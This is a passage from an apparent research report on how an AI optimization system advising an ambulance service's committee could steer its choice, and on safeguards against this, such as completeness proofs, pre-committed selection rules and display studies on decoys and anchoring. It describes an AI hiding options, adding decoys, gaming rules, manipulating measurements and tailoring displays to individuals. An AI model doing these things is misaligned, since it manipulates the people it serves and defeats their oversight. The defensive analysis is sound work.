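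To prove completeness, someone has to rule out every other policy by reasoning about all of them together. Bökler and colleagues show that this can be extremely hard. When routes through a network are judged on two quantities to be minimized, no efficient method can always decide whether a list of undominated routes is complete, unless P = NP (which would make many apparently hard problems easy). This holds even when the list has only two routes. Completeness is easier to check for some other problems. When the task is to split a network in two while minimizing the total weight of the links cut, efficient methods can list the whole front for any fixed number of objectives, so an auditor can run one and compare its output with the disclosed list.

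A system can also supply a proof that its list is complete. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for problems that consist of yes-or-no decisions and logical constraints. Each time the solver finds a solution, it adds a constraint that excludes everything the solution matches or beats on all objectives. When the constraints contradict each other, there are no more undominated solutions to find. The solver records each step in a form that a separate program can check, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the solver. On 300 test problems with two to five objectives, writing the proofs added 14% to 29% to the average solving time. Checking them took more than ten times as long as solving, which is acceptable for a yearly dispatch policy but not for an urgent decision.

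These proofs cover one solution for each combination of scores. If two policies save 56 lives at the same cost and both have a longest wait of 11 minutes, but that wait falls on different districts, the system can choose which policy to show and the proof will still be valid.

For an approximate set, an independent solver can answer a simpler question. The auditor names target scores, such as 57 lives, 9 minutes and $10m, and the solver must either return a policy that meets them or prove that no policy beats them all by more than the tolerance. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that an efficient method for building approximate Pareto sets exists exactly when this question can be answered efficiently. The auditor can ask it at every corner of a fine enough grid of target scores and so build an approximate set without help from the dispatch system. An ordinary search that finds no such policy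 does not prove that none exists, so the solver needs a method that can.

All of this depends on how the problem is described. If the dispatch system writes the description and assumes that vehicles wait only at existing stations, even a flawless proof won't cover policies that park them elsewhere. The service should therefore write or approve the constraints. When policies are neural networks that only a simulator can score, a proof is usually infeasible, and paying rivals to look for counterexamples may be the best available check.

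### Can suspicion force disclosure?

A well-known economic argument suggests that a disclosure rule might be unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and the seller can prove it at no cost or stay silent. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 or 4 would gain by disclosing. Once they do, buyers expect an average of 1.5 from the silent sellers, so sellers with quality 2 disclose as well. Only sellers with quality 1 have no reason to disclose, and buyers who understand this treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Economists call this unravelling.

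A committee could use the same reasoning. If it sees only three policies but knows that the system has found four, it can refuse to approve A until it sees the fourth, so the system gains nothing by hiding C.

The argument assumes that disclosure is cheap and impossible to fake. It also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, know what the seller wants them to believe, and become sceptical when the seller withholds the information. Evidence of quality often fits these assumptions, because every product has some quality and buyers can notice a missing test result.

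The committee cannot see that a policy is missing, because a list of three looks the same whether the search found three policies or found four and the system hid one. Suppose half of all searches find a policy like C, and a biased system always hides it. The committee never sees such a policy, so it cannot tell whether a given search found one. The committee could distrust every list, but then an honest system would have to prove that nothing is missing, which is often infeasible. The committee may also not know that the system favours A, and so not know which omissions to suspect.

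A log could restore part of the argument. If an outside party records every policy as soon as the system scores it, the committee knows which policies the system could have shown and can ask about any that it left out. The log would still not include policies that the system avoided scoring.

### What a complete list leaves open

Coverage guarantees limit what a system can leave out, but they don't stop it from adding options. Full disclosure even requires the system to show A2 and any other undominated near-copy of A. The system might find ten variants instead of A2, each saving a tenth of a life less and costing $10,000 less than the one before. Under a random order, the member who takes the first policy that saves at least 55 lives would then pick A or a variant 11 times in 12, compared with two times in three with A2.

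Limiting the list to the fewest options that meet the 10% tolerance would remove A2 and the variants, because C can stand in for all of them. It would also remove A. Among the measures that Boehmer and Wittmann compare, only uniformity guarantees that a list never contains two almost identical options. Coverage and directed coverage can both select such a pair if each option helps to represent a different part of the front.

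The system can steer more by choosing the objectives than by padding. If it scores policies only on lives and cost, A dominates B and C, since all three cost $10m and A saves the most lives. The complete front of the original four policies is then A and D, and the system can publish it with a valid proof. Conversely, adding an objective, such as wear on the vehicles, lets otherwise poor policies join the front. The service therefore has to name the objectives before the search, and it should be wary of any that the system proposes.

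Limited attention also weakens disclosure as a safeguard. If the position or highlighting of certain policies leads a committee to read only ten of 300, the rest are in effect omitted. Disclosure still helps, because a journalist or a rival company can read the other 290 and object. But an objection that arrives after the vote may come too late to change the dispatch policy.

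## Theory: selection rules fixed before the results are seen

The ambulance service can announce which options it will accept before the search begins, instead of controlling what the dispatch system shows. Economists have studied such rules since the 1970s as "delegation", usually in cases where a manager or regulator relies on a better-informed department or company. A simple rule protects the service fairly well, even if the system hides most of the options it finds.

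### The delegated-search model

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) models a principal who wants a good option but cannot search for one. An agent draws n options at random, each with one value for the principal and another for the agent. Before the search, the principal announces which options are eligible. The agent then proposes one option, and the principal accepts it if it is eligible. Otherwise both get nothing. The benchmark is direct search, in which the principal sees all n options and takes the best.

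The principal must know n and the distribution the values come from, and be able to check the value of whatever the agent proposes. The agent must prefer any accepted proposal to none. The principal doesn't need to know what else the agent wants.

In this model, the principal loses nothing by allowing only one proposal. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that for any more elaborate procedure the principal could commit to, some single-proposal rule gives the same result, provided the agent always acts in its own interest.

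Suppose there are two options, with values to the service spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system always proposes the acceptable option that is worst for the service. With no rule, the service gets the worse of the two, which averages 0.33. Direct search would average 0.67. If the service announces that it will accept only options worth at least 0.41, there are three cases:

- Both options pass (34% of the time). The system proposes the worse one, which averages 0.61.
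- One option passes (49%). The system has to propose it, and it averages 0.71.
- Neither passes (17%), and the service gets nothing.

For a threshold t, the overall average is 1/3 + t − t² − t³/3, which reaches its maximum of about 0.55 at t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The rule matters much more when the system has more options.

| | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.33 | 0.09 |
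| Best announced threshold | 0.55 (threshold 0.41) | 0.78 (threshold 0.77) |
| Direct search | 0.67 | 0.91 |

This works only if the service announces the threshold. If it kept the 0.41 secret and the system went on proposing the worse of the two options, the service would reject about two proposals in three and average only 0.21. Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Delegated online search* that a principal who commits in advance usually gains, because the commitment changes what the agent proposes.

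### Why half is guaranteed

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold always gives the principal at least half the expected value of direct search, however hostile the agent's interests. They derive this from the prophet inequality, which compares a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one, while the prophet sees them all in advance and takes the best. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold wins on average at least half as much as the prophet.

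To see the connection, line up the options from the agent's favourite to its least favourite. The agent proposes the first one that passes the threshold, just as the gambler would. The gambler's guarantee holds for every order of prizes, so the principal's holds for every set of preferences the agent might have. The proof goes as follows:

1. Set the threshold θ so that there is a 50% chance that at least one option passes.
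2. The best option is worth at most θ plus the sum of the amounts by which options exceed θ. If that sum averages S, direct search averages at most θ + S.
3. Half the time something passes, and the principal gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2.
4. Consider any one option. There is at least a 50% chance that all the others fail, and then, if this one passes, the agent has to propose it and the principal gets its full excess over θ. The values are independent, so this contributes at least half the option's average excess. Over all the options, that comes to S/2.
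5. The principal therefore averages at least (θ + S)/2, which is half the limit in step 2.

With two options, this recipe gives a threshold of 0.71 and an average of 0.42. That average is above the guaranteed 0.33 but well below the 0.55 that the best threshold achieves.

A simple case shows why no rule can guarantee more than half the value of direct search in general. Suppose a routine upgrade would certainly save one life a year, and an experimental one has a 1% chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves none. The system knows whether the experimental upgrade would work, and favours the routine one. Direct search would save 1.99 lives on average. If the service accepts the routine upgrade, the system always proposes it and saves one life. If the service refuses it, it gets the experimental upgrade when that works, which also saves one life on average.

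The guarantee rises to 63% (1 − 1/e) when the agent's interests are unrelated to the principal's instead of opposed to them. It approaches 75% for long searches if the principal can also see how much the agent gains and hold the proposals the agent likes best to a higher standard.

The ambulance service looks only at the checked value of one proposal, so the guarantee covers both omission and flattering descriptions. But this value has to be a single number, which is a problem for a committee that cannot weigh lives against minutes. The committee can still announce a limit on each, but the theorem doesn't establish how much it would lose by doing so.

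### When the assumptions fail

A service that doesn't know what to expect from the search cannot set a sensible threshold. Requiring 50 lives a year is useless if no policy saves more than 40, and lax if most save 90. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) points out that with only one agent, no rule can then guarantee any fixed share of the value of direct search. The paper also reviews work showing that competition helps when several agents each want their own proposal chosen. If the agents are symmetric and fully informed, some rule guarantees the principal a fixed share without knowing the distribution. If the principal does know the distribution, the share can approach 100% as the number of agents grows, as long as they have symmetric sets of options.

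The service could also learn what to expect by repeating the process every year and revising the rule. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this works well against an agent that considers only the current round. But a patient agent can hide an option that is good for the principal, so that the principal never learns to ask for it. If the agent values future rounds as much as the present one, no method of revising the rule is sure to overcome this. If the agent values future rounds less, the principal can weaken the incentive to hide options by delaying its response to what it learns.

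Checking the proposal may be costly or impossible. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the agent can lie about the options' values and each inspection has a cost for the principal. If consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple plans achieves at least a third of what the best possible procedure would: inspect the agent's proposal and accept it if it is good enough, or ignore the agent and pick the option with the highest expected value.

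Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2022), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study a principal who cannot check the options' values but knows how biased the agent is towards each one. Banning every option above a suitable level of bias gives the principal at least a third of the value that the best list of permitted options would. But even the best list can do much worse than searching the options directly. Suppose there are ten options, each with a 10% chance of being good, and the agent's biases are so strong that it always picks the permitted option it is most biased towards. The principal gets a good option 10% of the time, while direct search would find one 65% of the time.

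The guarantee also weakens when options expire, as building sites for a new ambulance station might. The agent must then propose or discard each option as it appears, and it tends to wait for its favourite while discarding options that suit the principal. Braun and colleagues show that the principal's guaranteed share can fall to the order of 1/n. In their two-round example, the principal does best by refusing an option worth 4 to her in the second round, because the agent likes it so much that it would otherwise discard everything in the first round to wait for it. The share rises to the order of k/n if the agent can see k rounds ahead or make k proposals, and it also improves if the two sides' interests don't differ too much.

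If the service chooses a package of upgrades within a budget, the guarantee is a little lower. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule fixed in advance can guarantee more than 41% of the value of direct search, up from the previous best of 11%. It also proves that no rule can guarantee more than about 48%.

All these guarantees hold only if the agent wants a proposal to be accepted. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (2026) shows that no guarantee is possible if the agent may gain nothing from an accepted proposal. This could matter for an AI system that favours the current dispatch policy, because it can keep that policy in place by submitting nothing acceptable.

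### An AI of unknown alignment

The service may not know whether its AI system has a target at all. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this problem with a treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1, so without further information it is best to treat nobody and score 0. Doctors then ask an AI how the result of a test, positive in 40% of patients, relates to who benefits. In the best case, the test identifies exactly those who benefit and the AI reports this, so the doctors treat only the positive group and score an average of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the test is just as accurate, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the negative group benefit and none of the positive group do. The doctors cannot detect the lie because it matches the known 40% overall benefit rate. They treat the negative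 group, all of whom are harmed, and score −0.6.

In the revised version, Fudenberg and Liang (2026), the designer can fix the share of patients to treat and leave the AI to choose which ones. If the share is 40%, the best case is still 0.4 and the worst improves to −0.4. The designer can also limit how informative the AI's inputs can be, and the best limits restrict some kinds of evidence more than others. When a treatment usually does harm, the default is to treat nobody, so an honest AI has little use for evidence about who would be harmed, while a misaligned one could use it to choose patients to harm. Suppose the inputs can show that a patient will certainly benefit, but can never put anyone's chance of benefit below 30%. If the AI may treat one patient in seven, the best case is 0.14 and the worst is −0.06. The possible gain is smaller than with the 40% share alone, but it is two and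 a half times the possible loss instead of equal to it.

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer weighs the best case against the worst. A cautious designer relies on the AI only for groups in which the treatment helps about half the patients, which is where the designer's own information is least useful. The model is about decisions that an AI makes itself, so little of it applies to menus. But the ambulance service could use the same idea by fixing how many vehicles each district gets and letting the system decide only where they wait.

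### Rules that screen and rules that pick the winner

A threshold only rules out options. In delegated search the agent chooses among those that remain, but in the dispatch case the committee chooses, and the display can influence its choice. If the service requires at least 50 lives saved a year, A, B and C all qualify, and the system can still promote A through order, wording and defaults.

A rule that picks the winner removes this influence. The earlier rule does this by selecting C, which saves the most lives among the options with no wait over 12 minutes. Such a rule should also include a way to break ties, such as a random draw committed to in advance.

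The system can still affect the result by hiding policies. If it favours B, it can leave out C so that the rule selects B. In the example with two options, a rule that takes the best option shown is no better than no rule, because the system can show only the worse one. The service needs either the full Pareto front, which means doing direct search, or a threshold and a willingness to reject every option shown if none meets it.

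### Gaming a known rule

A system that knows the rule can design options to fit it. The rule that removed the decoy A2 keeps any policy that costs at least $1m less than the one that beats it on lives and waiting time. The system could look for a replacement decoy that saves 57 lives with a 15-minute wait and costs $9m. A beats this policy on lives and waiting time, but the rule would keep it because it is at least $1m cheaper. The rule does at least require such a decoy to offer a real saving.

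The system could also steer the choice through the measurements. A fails the 12-minute limit because the average wait in one district is 14 minutes. If the system can merge that district with an equally busy neighbour where the average is 9 minutes, the combined average is 11.5 and A passes. The system could also exploit simulation error by testing hundreds of near-identical policies with true waits just over 12 minutes and submitting one that happened to score 11.9. The service should therefore fix the district boundaries along with the rule, and rescore the winner in fresh simulations.

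An AI system can game a selection rule most easily by helping to write it. The rule picks B with a limit of 10 minutes, C with 12, and A with 14. If the system can persuade the committee to adopt whichever of these limits it wants, its steering range returns to 1.

### Should preferences come before or after the front?

The main objection to prior rules is that people often work out their preferences only when they choose. A committee might choose a 10-minute limit because it sounds reasonable, without knowing that one more minute would save six more lives a year. Interactive methods, in which people see some options, state preferences and then see more, exist largely for this reason. *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) describes people giving their preferences step by step as they learn about the problem. *Interactive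 multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective* (Belton, Branke and colleagues) treats such learning as inherent in the method.

In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) argues that numerical weights are hard to state and interpret because their effect depends on the scales and units of the objectives. ParetoChat lets users ask for solutions in ordinary language, which a language model translates into settings for an optimizer. When Ceyhan applied it to assigning couriers to food orders, the model sometimes mistranslated what users wanted, so he recommends showing users the settings and letting them make corrections. These errors were unintentional, but a system designed to steer users toward a particular option could mistranslate their requests on purpose.

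People aren't always learning when they explore a Pareto front. Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, had management students search freely through the options in two realistic problems, and found persistent intransitive choices. Someone with intransitive preferences might prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A. A system that controls the order of comparison can then make any of the three win. To get A, it offers B against C, then the winner, C, against A.

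Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, argue that preferences must define the problem from the start, because a Pareto filter can discard the favourite option before anyone sees it. They constructed six problems, each with two performance measures. In three of them, the option with the highest overall preference was not on any Pareto front, regardless of whether they maximised or minimised each measure. This happens when people want a middle value. Suppose the ambulance service wants its crews busy about 70% of the time, since less wastes money and more exhausts them. A search that maximises busy time could discard a 70% policy in favour of a 90% one, and a search that minimises it could discard the 70% policy in favour of a 50% one.

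This is a sound objection to carelessly chosen objectives, but it doesn't show that people must settle every trade-off in advance. If the service tells the system to minimise the distance from 70%, the favourite policy returns to the Pareto front. The same fix works when two groups disagree about a measure, as they do in two of the six problems, if the search treats each group's satisfaction as a separate objective. The service must therefore decide before the search what counts as better on each objective, but it can decide afterwards how many lives a minute is worth.

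### Amending the rule

One compromise is to let people learn from a different front. The committee could study last year's policies, or a neighbouring city's, then fix its rule before seeing the new results. Similarly, the committee that reset the American lung allocation policy studied simulated trade-offs before choosing the weights, but fixed them before the policy ranked any actual patients. The compromise works only if the trade-offs are similar in both cases and the system with the target didn't produce the front people learn from.

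Another compromise is to let the committee amend its rule after seeing the results, provided it records the original rule, the winner under that rule, the change and the reasons. The committee needs some way to make such changes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economics of contracts to argue that later adaptation matters because nobody can specify every contingency in advance. It also warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep the final sign-off. The committee should therefore not let the dispatch system propose or draft amendments.

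The original rule limits steering even when the committee can amend it. If the original rule picks C, A can win only through an amendment. If no display could raise the chance of an amendment above 20%, A's chance of winning is at most 20%, and so is the steering range. Requiring a two-thirds vote for amendments would probably reduce that range.

The log is weaker protection. Suppose the committee raises the limit from 12 minutes to 14 and writes that four more lives a year justify the longer wait. The committee might have learned something about its priorities, or the display might have emphasized those four lives, and the log entry would be the same either way. To remove the system's immediate gain from persuading the committee, the service can apply amendments only from the following year, unless the original rule has produced something plainly unacceptable. However, the service may then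 spend a year with a policy the committee no longer wants.

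## Laboratory experiments on how options are displayed

The proofs so far show which kinds of steering a safeguard can block, but they don't measure how much steering affects people's choices. If decoys like A2 hardly affect anyone, the ambulance service can ignore them. Psychologists and designers of decision software have measured several of these effects. Their participants chose between lottery tickets, gyms, flats and posters. No AI system had produced the options, but some of the tasks were similar to choosing from a displayed Pareto front.

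### Decoys in a scatterplot

A scatterplot is a natural way to show trade-offs between two objectives, with one dot for each option. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2016), in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, tested whether decoys work in this format. In their first experiment, 305 online workers chose a gym based on its cleanliness and the variety of its machines. Some saw two gyms, and others also saw a decoy, which was a slightly worse copy of one of them. In the scatterplot, a decoy of the cleaner gym raised that gym's share of choices by 18 percentage points, but a decoy of the more varied gym raised that gym's share by only 3. The pattern reversed in a table of numbers, where a decoy raised the more varied gym's share by 20 points and lowered the cleaner gym's share by 6. Each group had only about 50 people, so much of this variation is probably noise.

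The second experiment was more precise and had more realistic displays. Each dot on a plot represented a lottery ticket, with its chance of winning on one axis and its prize on the other. Every plot had two undominated tickets, such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 50% chance of $20, along with 10 to 20 decoys clustered near one of them and a few other dominated tickets. The 73 participants saw each pair twice, several screens apart, once with the decoys near each ticket. They chose a ticket 15 percentage points more often when the decoys were near it (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). That difference is the steering range, as defined here, of a system that can choose between the two displays.

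Most choices did not change. People took the likelier win both times in 59% of the pairs and the larger prize both times in 10%. They followed the decoys in 23% of pairs and went against them in 8%, and the difference is the 15-point effect.

That estimate is somewhat too high for a whole population. The researchers excluded 27% of the people who submitted answers because they always chose the option with the higher chance of winning. Decoys made no difference to their choices, so including these people would reduce the average effect to about 10 points. The researchers had run an earlier version of the experiment with a different design, but its results were inconclusive.

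Decoy effects have two main explanations. A decoy may give people an easy reason for their choice, since they can say that the target beats the decoy. Or it may change how they see the objectives, for example by making a 50% chance of winning look better beside several worse ones. Either way, people seem to have little insight into the effect. When the researchers asked why one region of the plot had more tickets, 56 of 65 participants gave irrelevant or unintelligible answers. The ambulance service therefore shouldn't count on committee members to notice a decoy and report it.

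### Highlighting the front and deleting options

The simplest remedy is to hide every dominated ticket, but a ticket or policy that looks dominated may be the best one on an objective the software did not score. Dimara, Bailly and colleagues therefore tested two remedies that start with all the options on the screen (*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, 2018).

In the first test, an orange outline marked the two undominated tickets, and participants read in the instructions that only these were good choices. In the second, participants deleted tickets one at a time until only their choice remained. Each remedy had its own comparison group, which used an ordinary scatterplot.

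| Display | Participants | Decoy effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plot | 100 | 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Undominated tickets outlined | 107 | 5 | 0.7 to 11 |
| Ordinary plot | 102 | 8 | 4 to 12 |
| Deletion until one ticket remains | 101 | 1.3 | −1.3 to 4 |

Highlighting reduced the effect by 6 points (interval −1 to 12), so it may have done nothing. Deletion reduced it by 7 points (interval 2 to 11). The researchers describe the evidence for highlighting as weak and the drop from deletion as strong. The two reductions are almost the same size, and although the experiments make it more certain that deletion has any effect, they do not establish that it works better than highlighting.

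It is also unclear why deletion worked. The idea was that people would delete the bad tickets and then compare the two good ones, but in 65% of trials at least one decoy was still on the screen when they deleted one of the good tickets. In 30% of trials they deleted a good ticket near the start, perhaps because they had already decided. People took 14 minutes to make 20 choices with deletion and six and a half minutes with the ordinary plot, and the extra time may itself have helped.

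With highlighting, people finished 20 choices in a little over two minutes, while the comparison group took almost nine. They also picked dominated tickets slightly more often, despite the outlines. Speed is useful when shopping, but a committee choosing an ambulance policy has little need for it.

Showing only the Pareto front would remove every decoy in these experiments, because all of them were dominated. It would not remove A2, and highlighting the front would outline A2 as well as A. Deletion looks more promising for this kind of decoy, because a member can cross out A2 on the grounds that saving $100,000 isn't worth two lives and an extra minute, even though A doesn't dominate it. But the experiments had no undominated decoys, so we can only guess how well this would work.

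### Where decoys have less effect

The strength of a decoy may depend on the type of chart. *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 469 online participants chose coffee gift cards, magazine subscriptions, streaming services and phone plans. Adding a decoy raised the target's share from 54% to 65% overall, excluding the few choices of the decoy itself. The effect was statistically significant in a table, a scatterplot and a parallel-coordinates plot, which draws each option as a line across one axis per attribute. It was not significant in either of two kinds of bar chart.

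The bars may have helped people compare unit prices, which many said they were trying to do. But each format had only about 90 participants, and the effect for one of the bar charts was fairly close to significant (p = 0.077). The researchers also tested each format separately, and finding a significant effect in one but not another does not show that the two differ.

Other evidence suggests that decoys work best when options are presented as numbers. In an experiment by Frederick and colleagues, reviewed by Dimara and colleagues, a decoy nearly doubled the target's share when a table listed the gambles, but the effect disappeared when a pie chart showed the chance of winning. Some researchers have failed to reproduce earlier decoy effects with pictures, verbal descriptions and physical objects, although others dispute whether those tests were fair.

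This dispute offers the ambulance service little reassurance, because Pareto fronts are normally presented with numbers. If decoys work better in tables than in bar charts, the system can also steer through its choice of format. A system that favours A can use a table when the list contains A2 and a bar chart when it contains a near-copy of B. The service should choose the format itself or leave that choice to a separate presenter.

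People's own preferences seem to matter too. Jeong and colleagues found no significant decoy effect for phone plans, possibly because many people already knew how much data they needed.

### Balancing one decoy with another

Another approach changes the list rather than the chart. Teppan and Felfernig (2011), in *Decoy Effects in Financial Service E-Sales Systems*, argue that online sales systems concentrate on finding suitable products and largely ignore the psychological effects of showing them together. As Jeong and colleagues summarise, their method reduces decoy effects by removing decoys or adding opposing ones. They tested it with game characters rated on qualities such as mobility and punching power. Adding a decoy, a worse copy of one character, made the original more popular, and adding a worse copy of its rival reduced this effect.

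Opposing decoys are useful because it is often unclear whether an undominated option is a decoy, which makes removing it hard to justify. To balance A2, the ambulance service could look for a policy B2 that saves 48 lives, with a 9-minute wait and a cost of $9.9m. B2 is slightly cheaper than B but slightly worse on lives saved and waiting time, just as A2 is compared with A.

But the service can only add B2 if a policy with those scores exists. It would also have to add decoys for C and D, making the list about twice as long, and test whether each decoy shifts choices equally. A selection rule set in advance that removes A2 is simpler.

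Asking people how sure they feel would not show whether the list is balanced. Teppan, Friedrich and Felfernig (2010), in *Impacts of Decoy Effects on the Decision Making Ability*, report that decoys affect both people's decisions and their confidence in them. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, average confidence was about 5.9 out of 7 in every format, including those with clear decoy effects.

### Starting points

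When a front is too large to list, software can let people explore it step by step, but the solution they start from may affect their final choice. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested this by comparing two methods on a production-scheduling problem with three objectives. In the Zionts and Wallenius method, people started at a given solution and repeatedly said which direction of improvement they preferred. In the other, a free search, they could look at any solution. The starting solution influenced the final choice in the Zionts and Wallenius method but had no significant effect in the free search.

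This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial value. If it carries over to the dispatch case, more committees will finish near A when the system opens its display there, and letting members jump to any part of the front should reduce the effect. Free search is not a complete solution, though, because Korhonen and colleagues found persistent intransitive choices in that setting.

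Anchoring can also affect people's answers when software asks about their preferences. A common method is to ask for the midpoint in value between two outcomes. For waits between 8 and 14 minutes, a member names a wait such that a cut from 14 minutes to that wait is worth as much to them as a cut from that wait to 8 minutes. The analyst usually begins by suggesting a value. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) found with 320 participants that this suggestion changed people's answers and, as a result, the options' overall scores. Adding an opposing suggestion reduced the bias, as did making no suggestion.

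A small shift in a midpoint can change the winner. Suppose a member values the ten-life difference between A and B as much as the six-minute difference, and each is worth one point. A and B then tie with one point each, and C gets 0.6 for its lives. If the member's midpoint is 11 minutes, C gets another 0.5 for its wait and wins with 1.1. If a low suggestion moves the midpoint to 10 minutes, C gets only about 0.38 for its wait (drawing straight lines between the values the member has given) and comes last with 0.98.

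In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) studied the next step, in which people weigh the objectives against each other. The 336 participants considered flats that differed in rent, length of commute and distance to the shops, and said how much improvement in one attribute would make up for a full improvement in another. The analyst can measure every attribute against the one that matters most to the participant, or against the one that matters least. Consistent answers would give the same weights either way, but on average the participants' weights differed.

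| Attribute used for comparison | Weight of most important | Weight of middle | Weight of least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Least important | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Both | 58% | 30% | 12% |

Even these modest differences could decide between A and B. Suppose a committee cares most about lives, then waiting time, then cost, and scores each objective from 0 for the worst of the four policies to 1 for the best. A scores 0.59 and B 0.57 with the weights in the first row, but A scores 0.55 and B 0.61 with those in the second. C narrowly beats both in either case, so leaving it out could help a system steer the committee towards A or B. Individual participants' weights could shift much more, by up to 66 percentage points for the middle attribute, although an answer that unstable may reflect confusion more than anchoring.

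Sun and colleagues recommend making both comparisons and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. In their experiment, this gave less extreme weights for the two more important attributes. This result is partly due to the method itself, because weights that fit both sets of answers tend to fall between the weights that fit each set alone. With three attributes, the weight of the least important one must equal the value in the second row. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment cannot show that the combined weights are closer to what people want.

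The safer countermeasure is to keep these choices away from the optimizing system. The ambulance service can fix the starting points, the suggested values and the comparisons before the search begins. Otherwise a system that favours B could learn which comparison helps B and present it as the standard procedure.

### The pull of the middle

People can favour options in the middle of the displayed range even when the display has no decoys or starting point. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, arranged in a grid like those used by AI image generators. The researchers made the posters by hand to control how much they varied. In the varied sets, the posters ranged from sparse to busy, and two of the eight were at the centre of that range. People chose one of those two as their favourite 56%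 of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The posters' positions in the grid were random, so random ordering does not remove this tendency.

It is hard to tell how much of this the display caused, because people may simply like moderately busy posters. In sets where all the posters were similar, people chose the two posters counted as central only 34% of the time, and Chen and Jiao conclude that variety pushes people towards the centre. But those sets had four posters at the centre of the range, so the figure may be lower only because people spread their central choices over more posters.

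A better test keeps two options the same and changes what else is on the list. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky did this with cameras in a 1992 experiment. People choosing between a $170 camera and a better one for $240 split evenly. When a second group could also choose a still better camera for $470, 57% took the $240 model, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $240 camera was now the middle option, and people chose it more than twice as often as the cheapest. None of the three dominated another, because each more expensive camera was also better.

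This compromise effect is harder to deal with on a Pareto front than ordinary decoys. Removing dominated options doesn't stop it, and Dimara and colleagues note that highlighting the front doesn't address it either. The scatterplot experiments included only two undominated tickets in each plot, so their estimates don't cover this effect.

Disclosing the whole front helps somewhat, because the system cannot then create a middle option by hiding one of the extremes. But it can still search for a new extreme. Suppose the dispatch system favours A, which saves the most lives and has the longest wait. If it finds a policy that saves 63 lives at the same cost, with a 20-minute wait, that policy belongs on the front and A becomes a compromise. If the service has already ruled out waits over 15 minutes, the committee never sees the new policy.

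### Criteria fixed before seeing the candidates

A committee that settles its criteria before it sees any options should be harder to influence by any of these methods. The best-known experiment on this idea is about hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for a job as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. People tended to decide that the job required whichever credentials the male applicant had. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, this discrimination disappeared.

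Something similar could happen with dispatch policies. Committee members who like A because they saw it first may conclude that saving lives was always their main concern. If they had already written down a 12-minute limit, they would have to admit to changing their minds.

The evidence is limited, however. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants were already biased before the experiment, whereas in the dispatch case the display would create the bias. Their experiment had no decoys, defaults or changes in order, so it does not measure how much a prior commitment would reduce the steering range. Small psychology experiments from that period have also often failed to replicate. The case for prior selection rules therefore still rests mainly on theory.

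People often need help turning their priorities into limits or weights. The anchoring experiments suggest that a system can influence the resulting rule through the questions it asks, even if it never proposes a rule.

### Adaptive systems and serious decisions

An AI system might be able to steer people more than these experiments suggest. The lottery experiment placed decoys at random and did not tailor the displays to individual participants. A system that had observed thousands of choices could search for the most effective placement and adjust it to each person. People followed the decoys in 23% of pairs and went against them in 8%. If a system could predict who would do which, it could place the decoys accordingly and raise its steering range from 15 points to as much as 31. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of those changes must be random and therefore unpredictable.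 But a system could also combine decoys with a favourable order, a default and persuasive wording, while the experiments mostly varied one thing at a time.

High stakes could make the effects weaker or stronger. In the 2018 scatterplot experiments, participants earned lottery bonuses of about 50 cents and spent less than half a minute on each choice with the ordinary plots. The two good tickets had about the same expected payout, so following the decoys cost participants almost nothing on average. A committee has more time and more to lose. Its members may know the subject well and have firm priorities, both of which tend to reduce decoy effects, according to research that Dimara and colleagues cite.

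However, the same review links stronger decoy effects to having to justify a choice, which a public committee usually must do. A committee can easily write in its report that "A saves more lives than A2 and has a shorter wait," even though this doesn't compare A with B. Greater effort may not help much either. Dimara and colleagues cite evidence that paying people for good decisions makes them try harder but typically does not improve their performance when they lack the necessary skills. Participants in these display experiments chose alone, so the results don't show whether discussion among committee members would correct individual mistakes or amplify them.

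## Randomized trials with AI advisers that favour one option

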